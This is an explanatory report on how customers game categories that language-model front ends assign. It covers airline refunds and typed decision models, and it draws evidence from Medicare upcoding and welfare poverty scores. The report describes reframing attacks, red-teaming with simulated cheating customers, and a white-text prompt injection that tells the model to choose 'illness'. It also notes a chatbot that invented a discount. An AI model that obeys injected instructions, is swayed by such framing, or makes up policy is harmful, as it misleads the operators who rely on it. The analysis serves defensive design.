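# How customers game the categories a language model assigns, and how to design and check against it

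## How a customer's words reach fixed rules through a language model

Organisations that deal with large numbers of people sort them into categories and attach an outcome to each. An airline treats a passenger who fell ill differently from one who changed their mind, and benefits offices, insurers and repair services do much the same. Staff used to do the sorting, from forms and phone calls. Many services now use a language model for this, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary prose, and customers explain their problem to it in their own words.

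When one category pays more than another, some customers will game the categories, meaning they describe or alter their case to get a higher-paying category than the true facts warrant. People did this long before language models, but customers now write to software whose choice of category can depend on phrasing, and they can often try again with almost no effort.

### From message to refund

In a common design, the front end is a language model that talks with the customer and turns what they say into a category or a set of facts. The back end is a set of fixed rules, written in code, that always gives the same outcome for the same category or facts.

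Take an airline ticket that cost $400. The airline's refund rule recognises three reasons for not flying:

| Reason | Refund | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled the flight | $400 | The airline's own records |
| The customer is ill | $400 | Only the customer's account |
| The customer's plans changed | $0 | Only the customer's account |

A customer writes a few sentences about a fever, a wedding and a booking. The front end pulls out the booking number and picks one of the three reasons, or fills in some facts, such as whether the customer reports an illness and from what date. Code then looks up the fare, applies the refund rule and pays $400 or nothing. The customer writes the message *x* and receives *R*(*M*(*x*)), where *M* is the front end and *R* is the refund rule. The airline wrote *R* and can test every branch of it. It also chose *M*, but cannot list everything *M*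 will do.

Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, describes a front end like this in its own products. A small language model reads each request and assigns it one of up to 200 topics. The topic determines which tool is used, not what payment is made, but the process is otherwise the same.

Some category mistakes cost more than others. If the front end confuses a cancellation with an illness, the customer gets $400 either way, but confusing an illness with a change of plans changes the payout by $400. A front end could sort 95% of messages correctly and still have all its errors between illness and change of plans, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much money is at risk.

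### Why the rules sit in code

The airline could do without the back end by pasting its refund policy into the language model's instructions and letting the model decide the whole case. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested how well models apply written rules in this way. Simpson, Kozak and Doake work for Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine, and they compared the engine with eight language models on 225 test cases. Each model received the text of a rule and a list of facts about an applicant or a claim, and had to answer "eligible" or "not eligible". Two of the four sets of rules came from real UK naturalisation requirements. The other two, a statute on certifying spacecraft crews and a construction insurance policy, were invented. Not every model was tested on every set.

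The difficult cases involve exception chains: A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B. The spacecraft statute asks for 500 flight hours and a licence. People of 60 and over need neither, unless the mission is orbital, and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt at any age. With *h* for flight hours, the whole chain fits on one line:

$$\text{passes} = (h \ge 500 \wedge \text{licence}) \ \vee \ (\text{age} \ge 60 \wedge \neg\,\text{orbital}) \ \vee \ (h \ge 1000)$$

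In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the leading models, got 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases right. All seven mistakes were wrongful refusals, and they were stubborn: ten attempts at each case produced 70 wrong answers. A 59-year-old pilot with 1,000 hours failed every time, apparently because the model tied the veterans' exemption to age. The researchers then told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrongful refusals fell from seven to four, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared where there had been none, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. (They tried only one such prompt on the full set, so a better one may exist.)

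Much of this had disappeared by April. With the same prompt and model name, Claude Opus 4.6 now got 67 of 68 right, while the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. On 20 harder insurance cases, three of four set-ups of leading models failed the same case, and GPT-5.4, set to reason briefly before answering, got all 20 right.

So accuracy is a weaker argument for code than the paper's title suggests, and it will probably keep weakening as models improve. The engine's perfect score on these cases was also nearly guaranteed, since the benchmark's correct answers come from the same coded rules as the engine's verdicts. Stability is a better argument. An auditor can read a coded rule, and the rule gives the same answer until somebody edits it, whereas a company that checks a model in March can't be sure that the model of the same name will behave the same way in April.

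Companies also have a legal reason not to let a chatbot improvise policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a bereavement discount its chatbot had made up, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026).

### What the code leaves exposed

Coded rules do not help with the earlier step of extracting facts from a customer's words. In the 225 cases, the facts were already in separate fields, such as age 59, 1,000 hours and no licence. Real customers write in prose, and Simpson and colleagues say the benchmark does not test extracting facts from it.

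In a separate trial on 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks, a language model extracted the facts from a text and a rules engine applied the rule. Together they got 900 right, more than any of three leading models working alone. They erred on 3.0% of cases in tasks whose rules combine several conditions, and on 5.4% in tasks with a single clause, where the engine does little more than pass on the extractor's yes or no. The 3.0% is three mistakes in 99 cases, so the gap may be chance. The airline's refund rule is like the single-clause tasks, because once the front end has picked illness, the code has almost nothing left to decide. The LegalBench texts also weren't written to get a refund, as a customer's message may be.

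A second experiment gives some idea of how wording alone can matter. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026) ran 300 synthetic banking cases through the model Llama 3.1 70B at Santander bank's AI lab. With the policy only in the model's instructions, 42% of decisions were correct. When code decided the clear-cut cases and three other controls were added, 91% were correct. This difference probably overstates the benefit of code, because code settled only about a third of the cases, too few to explain a rise of 49 points by themselves, and a scoring rule determined the correct answers.

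The rewording test is more useful here. The researchers reversed the order of the fields and softened the language about risk, without aiming for any particular outcome. This changed 33% of decisions under the text-only policy and 26% with the coded gates in place. Rewording cannot change a decision made by a coded gate, so if the gates again settled a third of the cases, all the changes were in the other two thirds, and roughly 39% of the decisions left to the model changed. Moving some decisions into code protected them from rewording but seems not to have made the model's remaining decisions any more stable.

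### Typed decision models

Typed decision models, which came on the market in September 2026, closely fit the front end's job. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines one as a model that takes a description of a case and a question with a finite list of answers, and returns a probability for each answer and no free text. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which learns its labels in training, a typed decision model accepts whatever list the company sends with the request. The first commercial one was TypeSafe's Jev, and Microsoft had released a competitor by mid-October (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*).

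TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to Jev lists three types of question. A "Noul" question asks whether a statement is true and returns a number from 0 to 1. A "Choice" question returns one option, with a probability for each. A "Score" question places the case on a scale. Developers writing the back end could misread this score, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains is the average level weighted by probability, not the most likely level. A case equally likely to be a 0 or a 4 gets a score of 2. TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask about one narrow thing at a time and combine the answers with logic in their own code, which again divides the work between a front end and a back end.

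Given the airline's three reasons, such a model might return 0.62 for illness, 0.35 for a change of plans and 0.03 for a cancellation. The back end takes the highest and pays $400. The probabilities come from a standard formula,

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_{l=1}^{k} \exp(z_l/T)}$$

where *k* is the number of options, *z<sub>j</sub>* is the model's raw score for option *j*, and *T* controls how strongly the result favours the top score. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a message that fits none of the reasons still gets one of them, unless the airline adds an option such as "unclear". It also means that a customer does not need to make an illness convincing in any absolute sense. Illness only has to score higher than a change of plans.

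In the founder's announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) claims that Jev cannot hallucinate. This is true only in the narrow sense that Jev cannot return an answer outside the list, since it can still choose the wrong answer from the list. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats staying on the list and being correct as separate properties, and cites studies in which just the names of the options affected the answers. Jev is also not perfectly repeatable. In one study that Tang and Zheng cite, 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers ran the identical input again. Their review covers 28 papers from the first days after the release, so it is early evidence, but it finds Jev's clearest gains in speed and cost. The typed output itself had shown no accuracy advantage over comparable ways of reading probabilities from a language model.

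### Four ways to steer the category

Suppose a customer booked the $400 flight to attend a friend's party, but the friend has moved the party to another month. The customer also has a slight cold, which would not have stopped the trip. The true category is a change of plans, and the correct refund is $0.

The customer might report all of this truthfully and then argue that a cold is an illness, that the policy covers illness, and that a considerate person does not take a cold into an aircraft cabin. Reframing like this steers the category by interpretation or emphasis, without stating any false or new fact. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) describes an automated attack that uses only reframing. One language model writes comments on a case, and another discards every comment that adds a fact. The remaining comments reinterpret a fact already on record, supply an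 extra step of reasoning, stretch the test the question applies, or make a wrong option look better supported. These comments overturned 34.7% of the decisions Jev had got right. Reframing is awkward for a company because the message contains no untrue statement to check or punish.

The customer can also mention the cold and leave out the party, and every sentence is still true. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated cheating customers, built at IBM, with a separate component for omission. That component identifies true details that would get the request refused, such as a cheap fare class or a change of plans, and tells the simulated customer not to mention them. A direct question from the front end ("Has anything else about your trip changed?") makes omission harder, because a customer who wants to hide the party then has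 to dodge the question or lie.

The third way to steer the category is to lie, for example by claiming a high fever or saying that the airline cancelled the flight. Nakash and colleagues use almost the same two examples. In the airline example, the back end can catch the lie about the cancellation by looking up the flight, if someone has programmed it to do so, but it has no record against which to check the fever.

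Finally, the customer can give the model instructions, for instance by hiding a line of white text in an attached letter that tells it to choose illness. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It seems to be the weakest of these methods against typed decision models. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that injected instructions steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the attacker's target. A front end that chats freely may be easier to steer with such instructions. Either way, filtering out hidden instructions doesn't stop customers from arguing for a category, leaving out facts or lying.

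### Honest mistakes and learning the right words

Plenty of wrong categories involve no gaming. A passenger whose flight left five hours late may sincerely believe that the airline cancelled it. The model makes mistakes too, and these probably hurt people who need an exemption more than others. Simpson and colleagues point out that exemptions exist for people who cannot meet the standard condition, and that these people are the most likely to be wrongly refused. Illness works like an exemption in the refund rule, because a customer who simply does not fly gets nothing. If a sick passenger's email dwells on the ruined holiday, the model could easily file it under change of plans.

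Suppose a customer with a severe migraine writes that something has come up and she can't travel on Friday. The front end picks "change of plans" and the back end pays nothing. She reads on a travel forum that illness counts, writes again to say that she is ill, and gets her $400. She changed her wording to get a different category, but this isn't gaming, because the true facts warrant that category. The test is whether the category fits what happened to her, regardless of her motive or wording.

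But a healthy customer can copy the same sentence from the same forum. The two messages may then match word for word, and no front end, however accurate, can tell them apart from the text. Wang and colleagues count a change of decision as legitimate only if it follows from a change of facts by an authorised source, meaning a record or person whose statements the service allows to settle a fact. They count every other change as manipulation. This definition works well for comments from bystanders, but less well for a customer who is the only witness to her own migraine. If the airline authorises customers to state their own illness, it accepts the healthy customer's lie along with the sick customer's true account. If it does not, the sick customer's second message counts as manipulation, and she gets no refund until a doctor writes her a note.

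## Estimating the scale of gaming: evidence from medical billing

A sick customer and a healthy one can send the airline the same message, so the airline can't count false illness claims by reading its messages. It can look instead at American medical billing, where researchers have measured gaming in other ways. Doctors and insurers describe patients in codes, fixed rules determine the payment for each code, and economists have several times compared the codes used before and after payments changed.

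They look for upcoding, which means recording a patient or service under a code that pays more than the true one. Many researchers use the word more loosely. Dafny and Dranove (2006), in *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, apply it to everything from carefully documenting all of a patient's conditions to falsifying records. Careful documentation isn't gaming, so most of the figures below mix gaming with honest record-keeping.

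### From diagnosis to payment

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Since 1984 it has paid hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, whatever the stay costs the hospital. The hospital assigns the patient to a diagnosis-related group, a category of similar cases, and each group has a weight. Leaving out extra payments for teaching hospitals and for hospitals with many poor patients, the formula is

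$$\text{payment} = \text{base rate} \times \text{weight}$$

In 1990 the weights ran from 0.1186 for false labour to 13.4638 for a respiratory diagnosis with a tracheostomy. At a base rate of $3,165, typical for a city hospital in 1988, each extra 0.1 of weight earned the hospital about $317. Doctors and coding clerks act as the front end here, and the formula is the back end.

Medicare also pays private insurers to cover people who prefer them, under a programme called Medicare Advantage. The insurer gets a yearly sum per person, which rises with a risk score. Medicare computes the score from age, sex, a few other characteristics and the diagnoses recorded the year before. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, gives an example in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). For an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, an insurer would have received $8,010 in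 2022. Recording vascular disease as well would have raised the payment by 45%, to $11,630. In traditional Medicare, where the government mostly pays doctors by procedure, recording the same diagnosis would usually have earned the doctor nothing.

### What hospitals did when the price gap widened

Upcoding is hard to detect because Medicare's prices normally follow costs. If hospitals use a code more after its price rises, their patients may have become sicker. *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny, 2005) examines a case in which prices changed for a reason other than costs.

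In 1987, 190 of the 473 groups came in pairs that shared a diagnosis. The top group in each pair included everybody over 69 and younger patients with complications, while the bottom group included younger patients without complications. Officials then noticed that age had very little effect on costs and complications had a large one, so from 1988 they sorted patients by complications alone. When they recalculated the weights, payments for the top groups rose by 11.3% on average and payments for the bottom groups fell by 6.2%. At a typical city hospital, the reward for recording a complication rose by about $550 per admission.

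The new prices applied to 43% of Medicare admissions, and hospitals moved patients into the groups whose prices had risen most. This earned them an extra $330–425 million a year, according to NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* (2011), a summary of Dafny's work. Hospitals did this more for diagnoses where the gap between the top and bottom prices had widened more, and for-profit hospitals did it most. The response was mostly in the records, and Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or gave them more care.

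This is good evidence that a wider price gap moves more cases into the better-paid category, but weaker evidence of lying. Before 1988 a hospital gained nothing by noting a complication in a 75-year-old, because age alone put the patient in the top group. Some of the complications that appeared afterwards were probably real but would previously have gone unrecorded. A price gap gives people a reason to mention true things as well as false ones, just as the migraine patient mentioned her illness once she learned that it counted.

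Hospitals were also slow to take the money. Dafny and Dranove calculated each hospital's "room to upcode", which is how far its average weight would rise, multiplied by 100, if it moved every patient in a bottom group to the matching top group. The rule change lifted the median from 1.3 in 1987 to 6.3 in 1988, and a year later the median was still 5.7. In for-profit chains it fell faster, from 6.0 to 4.8. So the typical hospital's unused room shrank by about a tenth in a year, and by about a fifth in the for-profit chains. (No honest hospital could use all of it, since many patients really have no complications.)

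### Vague categories and the people who fill them in

*Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) looked at pneumonia and respiratory infections, two kinds of diagnosis that are often hard to tell apart. Hospitals received about $2,000 more for a respiratory infection. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these cases in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, by 23 points at hospitals that stayed for-profit and by 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership.

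Patients may differ a bit between hospitals, but it is hard to see why their lung disease would become so much more severe after a hospital changed owners. The rate of upcoding also fell after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity made the expensive code riskier to use. There is some evidence that non-profit hospitals surrounded by for-profit ones upcoded almost as much as their neighbours.

Severity leaves similar room for judgement. MedPAC found that private insurers recorded diabetes without complications less often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes with complications far more often. The insurers that coded most heavily reported acute complications at twice the rate for similar patients. (Medicare has since made its three diabetes categories pay the same.)

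A working paper by Meyers and colleagues (2025), which MedPAC summarises, suggests that who keeps the record matters a great deal. The researchers followed patients whose family doctor joined a corporate chain of practices. Many of the contracts that such chains sign give the practice part of the money an insurer earns from extra diagnoses. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and by 35% within five, but they didn't use more care, and risk scores computed from their prescriptions didn't rise. Prescriptions are a useful check because somebody has to take the drug, whereas a diagnosis only has to be entered in the record.

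### Telling heavier coding from sicker members

If members of private insurers have higher risk scores than people in traditional Medicare, the insurers may be coding more, or sicker people may be choosing private insurance. *Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2015) avoids this ambiguity by using the average score across both groups in a county.

Imagine a county with 1,000 Medicare patients and an average score of 1.00, where 100 people then move to private insurers. If each person would get the same score on either side, the county average stays at 1.00. This is true even if the 100 are the sickest people in the county, because the county still contains the same 1,000 people. But if private insurers give the same person a higher score, the average goes up. Write *m* for the private share of the county, *r*<sub>0</sub> for the average score with everybody in traditional Medicare, and *δ* for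 the extra score that a typical person gets from being on the private side. Then

$$\bar{r} = r_0 + \delta m$$

and the slope of this line is the coding effect. Who chooses to move has no influence on it, as long as the extra score is about the same for everyone.

After 2006, private enrolment grew much faster in some counties than in others, which let Geruso and Layton estimate the slope. Each 10-point rise in the private share went with a rise of 0.64 points in the average score, so *δ* is 6.4%. They also used the fact that a year's scores come from the previous year's diagnoses, so a coding effect should show up a year after people switch. Real illness could not plausibly explain a jump of this size, because 39% of everyone in the market would have had to become diabetic to produce it.

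By a member's second year the effect reached 8.7%. These numbers come from a 2018 revision of the working paper. The published 2020 result is nearly the same, which MedPAC gives as about 6% in the first year and about 2% more in the second. The researchers also separately followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65. The gap in scores between those who later chose private insurers and those who chose traditional Medicare had been steady for years, but it jumped once they joined Medicare.

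The effect was also larger where doctors or hospitals owned the insurer. Scores there were 16% higher than in traditional Medicare, nearly triple the effect at other insurers, which have to get independent doctors to write any extra codes they want. Overall, Geruso and Layton estimated the excess payment at $10.2 billion a year, or about $650 per member, before any correction by the government. Like the hospital figures, this includes payment for some extra diagnostic work that patients may value, as well as for outright fraud.

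### The 2026 estimate and the dispute over it

MedPAC projects that private members' scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of comparable people in traditional Medicare. The law requires Medicare to cut the scores by at least 5.9% to allow for this. That leaves 1.10 × 0.941 ≈ 1.04, so the scores are still about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion out of $615 billion in total payments. (KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* attributes $28 billion to coding in 2026, but this is MedPAC's figure for 2025.)

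The gap before the cut was 17% in 2023. It has since fallen, mainly because Medicare introduced a new scoring model that dropped or limited many of the diagnoses private insurers coded most heavily. Insurers also vary widely around the average. In 2024 the ten largest ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above it.

For these estimates, MedPAC compares groups of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status, and attributes the remaining difference in scores to coding. In June, MedPAC (2026) listed this assumption among its method's limitations. The estimate is too high if private members are sicker than their age and sex suggest, and too low if they are healthier. Several academic estimates from 2025 that used other methods were slightly higher than MedPAC's.

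Insurers think the true figure is far lower. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the coding gap at only 1.5–2%. The memo compares this with MedPAC's 10% without saying whether the smaller number is before or after the 5.9% cut. If it is after the cut, the matching MedPAC figure is 4%, and the two estimates are much closer. AHIP, the insurers' trade body, argues in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) that the agency rebutted MedPAC when it kept the cut at 5.9%. This argument seems weak because 5.9% is the legal minimum and the agency has never gone above it, so keeping the cut there doesn't measure the coding gap.

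The new scoring model adds further uncertainty because insurers may adapt to it. Albanese and colleagues expect the recent reforms to shrink the problem significantly. In a comment on their work, *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) call for more research on how insurers will respond. MedPAC also warns that its projection doesn't explicitly allow for this adaptation.

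Insurers could argue more convincingly that fuller coding can be more accurate. MedPAC partly agrees. Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every diagnosis, so private insurers' longer records may sometimes be more accurate. But the government would overpay even then, because it based its prices on traditional Medicare's incomplete records.

To see why, suppose that 1,000 patients cost $7,000 a year each, and that 100 of them have vascular disease, which adds $3,000. The true total is $7.3 million. If traditional Medicare records the disease for only 50 of the 100, the costs of the other 50 end up in the average for people without the diagnosis. Prices based on these records would be a basic payment of $7,158 and a supplement of $2,842 for vascular disease. An insurer that covers the same kind of people and truthfully records all 100 cases then receives $7.44 million,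 about 2% too much.

The airline could make the same mistake. Suppose it budgets for illness refunds using figures from an old web form that few sick customers filled in, then replaces the form with a language model that asks every customer what went wrong. Illness refunds will rise above the budget even if nobody games the categories.

Sicker members probably don't explain the extra codes. MedPAC cites Oseran and colleagues (2025), who used medical records and lab results and found obesity and chronic kidney disease no more common among private members than in traditional Medicare. Yet in the data that insurers submit for payment, Kronick and colleagues (2025) found obesity recorded 96% more often and Stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often. The comparison still can't separate fuller records from false ones, because traditional Medicare may fail to record obesity in about half of the patients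 who have it.

### AI tools and the search for missing codes

Private insurers pay nurses and medical assistants to search old notes for diagnoses that nobody reported. MedPAC found that these chart reviews turned up 9.0 million conditions in 2022 that appeared in no other record of a visit that year, and that these conditions accounted for about $24 billion in payments in 2023. Some insurers and their suppliers appear to use AI to pick out the charts most likely to bring in money. MedPAC's sources for this date from 2020, and it doesn't estimate how much the AI adds.

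Several lawsuits allege that insurers use chart reviews to find new codes but not to check the codes they have already submitted. A search like this raises payments even if every code it finds is correct, since it fixes only the mistakes that cost the insurer money. The same would apply if a customer asked an AI assistant to look for reasons to get a refund.

AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, act at an earlier stage because they help write the record. They could raise billed severity by suggesting conditions the patient doesn't have or by including real ones that the doctor might not have taken the trouble to type, and the bill would look the same either way.

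MedPAC's figures show no surge up to 2024. Under the old scoring model, the coding gap grew by 0.7 points from 2023 to 2024, compared with about 1.6 points a year from 2019 to 2023. This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because the 2024 scores come from diagnoses made in 2023, so newer tools could not have affected them. The figures also measure the gap between private and traditional Medicare, and a doctor who uses a note-taking tool with every patient would raise coding in both.

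Evidence from hospitals has a similar problem. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue?* quotes researchers who think government and private payers spend billions more each year than historical rates would predict. That comparison may well pick up an effect of AI, but it can't separate it from everything else that has changed in hospitals.

### From billers to customers

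Billers are professionals. Dafny and Dranove note that upcoding takes trained coders, sophisticated software and sometimes consultants, whose fees can run into millions of dollars a year. A hospital can spread these costs over thousands of admissions and learn from each refusal. An airline customer with one missed flight has no staff, may not know which reason will get them paid, and might never claim again. On these grounds alone, customers should game less than billers do.

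Other differences suggest that the airline should expect more gaming than medical billing shows. An insurer usually needs a doctor to record the diagnosis, an auditor can ask for the medical record afterwards, and a biller who deliberately misstates a diagnosis commits fraud under federal law. The airline's customer writes the whole account alone, about a fever that nobody else saw, and in practice probably risks little more than a refusal. In Medicare Advantage, coding rose most at insurers owned by doctors or hospitals, where the people who gained from a diagnosis also controlled the record, as all of the airline's customers do with their own accounts.

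The health risk assessment may be the closest thing in Medicare to a customer's message, because this check-up sometimes relies on what patients report about themselves. In 2022, a third of the conditions these assessments identified appeared in no other record of care that year, and MedPAC links those conditions to $15 billion in payments. Many of the conditions may be real. But patients had little to gain from having them recorded, unlike a customer who wants $400 back, so self-reports can be unreliable even without a strong motive to exaggerate.

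AI assistants may remove much of the billers' advantage in skill. Between 1989 and 1992, about 3.3% of the independent hospitals that Dafny and Dranove studied joined a for-profit chain, mostly by handing over their management. The hospitals with the most room to upcode were 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to join than those with the least. Those that joined then upcoded more than similar hospitals that stayed independent. So outside managers seem to have supplied a skill, or a willingness, that these hospitals lacked.

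A customer who asks an AI assistant to write a refund request gets outside help for almost nothing. The assistant can read the airline's policy and ask the customer about details that would count. If thousands of customers use the same assistant, its maker could learn which requests succeed, even though each customer claims only once. Billing data can't show how many people would use an assistant this way, or how many assistants would refuse to help with a lie.

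Anyone who borrows a number from billing also needs to check what it measures. Suppose 1,000 of the airline's customers cancel in a month, of whom 300 are ill and 700 have changed their plans. The correct refunds total $120,000. The table applies some of the billing figures to that month.

| Figure from billing | Extra illness refunds | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payments rise by 6.4% (Geruso and Layton) | 19 | about $7,700 |
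| Better-paid share rises by 10 points (Silverman and Skinner, non-profit hospitals) | 100 | $40,000 |
| Better-paid share rises by 23 points (Silverman and Skinner, for-profit hospitals) | 230 | $92,000 |

The 6.4% is an average over a patient's whole risk score, including parts such as age that no one can inflate. The pneumonia figures come from a single unclear boundary between two categories with very different prices, which is much more like the airline's boundary between illness and a change of plans. They built up over seven years in an industry full of professional coders, so they are a poor forecast for the airline's first month but a better guide to how much the airline could lose through the refund rule if customers get good at gaming it.

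## Estimating the scale of gaming: evidence from applicants, patients and shoppers

Research on people who describe their own case to get a benefit, a doctor's appointment or a refund is patchier than research on medical billing. There are good studies of governments' poverty registers, and patients have told interviewers what they do to get seen. There is little evidence on shoppers beyond the retail industry's own estimates.

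### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began using a score to decide who got subsidised health insurance. Interviewers went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods and asked about each family's members, housing, utilities and education. A computer program turned the answers into a score between 0 (poorest) and 100, and urban families with 47 or less qualified. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the program, while each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

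Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in Colombian towns and cities from 1994 to 2003. At first, many Colombians thought having an interview was enough to qualify for social programs, and municipalities conducted many interviews just before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the national government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more families scored just below the eligibility cutoff of 47 than just above it, and the imbalance grew until 2003.

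A recession made many Colombians poorer in 1999, but it shouldn't have pushed families' scores to one side of a particular number. To check, Camacho and Conover applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers didn't affect anyone's benefits, and found no jump in the scores at 47.

They also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and mostly got the same score as the one on file, so the cheats had generally changed the answers rather than the scoring program. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and a score of 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously like those of another family in the same place and month. About 97% of them fell below the threshold, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey.

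Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had false scores, a third of the number who should have qualified. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it relies on the household surveys for the actual number of poor people.

Officials were probably responsible for most of the cheating that Camacho and Conover document. The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election, when a mayor's party would benefit most from voters' gratitude. Families may have lied too. Some reportedly hid belongings or borrowed children for the interview, but we can't tell from the records how common this was.

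The release of the formula may not explain all of the cheating, because it wasn't an experiment and something else was changing at about the same time. Voters were gradually learning that they needed a low score as well as an interview, which gave officials a new reason to cheat. But it is hard to see how officials could have moved so many families just under 47 without knowing roughly how much each answer changed the score.

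### Learning a secret formula by trial and error

Colombia brought in a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. Gaming continued, with clearer signs that families were doing it themselves. CONPES's *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a report by the government's economic and social policy council, describes how people gamed the second version of the score, which took account of a neighbourhood's official wealth band. They asked for a lower band than their own on the form, and nobody checked.

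The third version dropped the wealth band, but local offices could calculate a preliminary score before the official one came out. Staff and residents could therefore find out which changes lowered the score without knowing the formula. In one of CONPES's examples, a family that had lived in a house reported that it now lived in a single room, and its score fell from 12 to 5.1 although nothing else had changed.

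The register's totals also look suspicious. One type of housing never accounted for more than 7% of answers in national surveys, but in the poverty register it accounted for 24% in the 14 main cities, 32% in other urban areas and 43% in the countryside. Poor families' greater incentive to register can't explain much of the difference, because the register held 35.8 million people, most of the country.

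Other families did not report changes in their circumstances. About 74% of the people in the register had information from 2009–2011 that nobody had updated. In focus groups, people said they thought a job or a new appliance would raise their score and make them lose their benefits. Slow paperwork also discouraged people from updating their information. CONPES adds that the penalties for false answers were unclear.

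In January 2026 Colombia began to replace the score with an income register that cross-checks several databases, according to El Cronista's *Reclasificación del Sisbén*. The official text, on the site of the government department Función Pública, still allows the register to use self-reported income.

### The televisions that Indonesians stopped mentioning

Indonesia also uses a census of household possessions to decide who gets help. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment built into the 2015 census of 25 million households. The government had held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would affect benefits, but only a few staff in Jakarta knew the formula.

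In randomly chosen provinces, the census included a question about whether the household owned a flat-screen television. In the other provinces, it included one about how many rooms the home had. A separate random draw determined whether each province also got a question about mobile phone SIM cards or one about toilets. The final formula used none of these answers, but households didn't know that. If they thought a television would count against them, they might stop buying televisions or stop reporting them.

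About six months later, a national government survey unrelated to benefits asked about the same items. In the provinces with the television question, the share of households that reported owning a television was 1.7 percentage points lower, a drop of about 15%. Yet shop figures showed no fall in sales. Sales would have had to fall by 61% to explain the survey answers, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 4%. So people still had their televisions but had stopped reporting them. A year later the difference had disappeared.

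The other three questions had no detectable effect. Interviewers can usually see how many rooms a home has and what kind of toilet, whereas a family can hide a television under a cloth. SIM cards are even easier to hide, but the average household had two, so they were hardly a sign of wealth. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that if the formula had counted these items, denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

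The "lack" of distortion in the paper's title therefore refers to what people bought. People did change what they told interviewers. Roughly one in seven television owners denied having a television, even though the survey could not affect their benefits. The experiment did not measure how honestly people answered the census itself, where they had more reason to lie.

The study also didn't examine corruption among officials, so it can't show that Indonesia had none. But several differences probably made large-scale gaming easier in Colombia. Colombian officials knew the formula and the threshold, controlled the records and could win votes by altering thousands of them. An Indonesian household answered a single form covering 34 housing characteristics and possessions, and could only guess which ones counted. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the two studies how much keeping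 the formula secret reduced gaming. Colombia's later experience suggests that secrecy helps little once people can see their scores.

For a family, going without a television is also harder than denying that they own one. Similarly, few of the airline's customers will make themselves ill to get $400 back, but saying that they were ill takes almost no effort. The airline's rule is also much easier to game than Indonesia's, because customers can read it on the website and a single fact decides whether they get the full amount or nothing.

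### Patients who need to sound urgent

British family doctors don't charge for appointments, so their practices ration them largely by urgency, and patients who sound urgent can get help sooner. In *Patient experiences of an online consultation system*, patients valued a quick reply through an online form because a routine appointment typically meant a wait of two to three weeks.

All UK practices have had to offer online consultation forms during opening hours since October 2025. Patients sent almost 6 million in July 2025, up from 3.4 million a year earlier, according to Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) in *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*. They interviewed 20 practitioners and 21 patients in and around Bristol. Many practitioners said that some patients, especially those with severe anxiety, sent repeated requests because the forms were so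 easy to use.

*Access to general practice appointments and sustainable change* reports that some patients said they had exaggerated their symptoms to get an urgent appointment. The study drew on observation at eight English practices and interviews with 70 staff and 74 patients. The practices had limited how far ahead people could book, because patients with distant appointments often failed to turn up. The limit increased demand for urgent appointments. One receptionist began calls by asking for the patient's name and whether the matter was so urgent that they had to be seen that day, so any caller could work out which answer to give.

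Some of this exaggeration results from the choices on offer. At a practice that offers mostly same-day appointments, a patient who would happily wait ten days may have no truthful way to ask for that. The patient might have described the problem accurately if they could have booked ahead.

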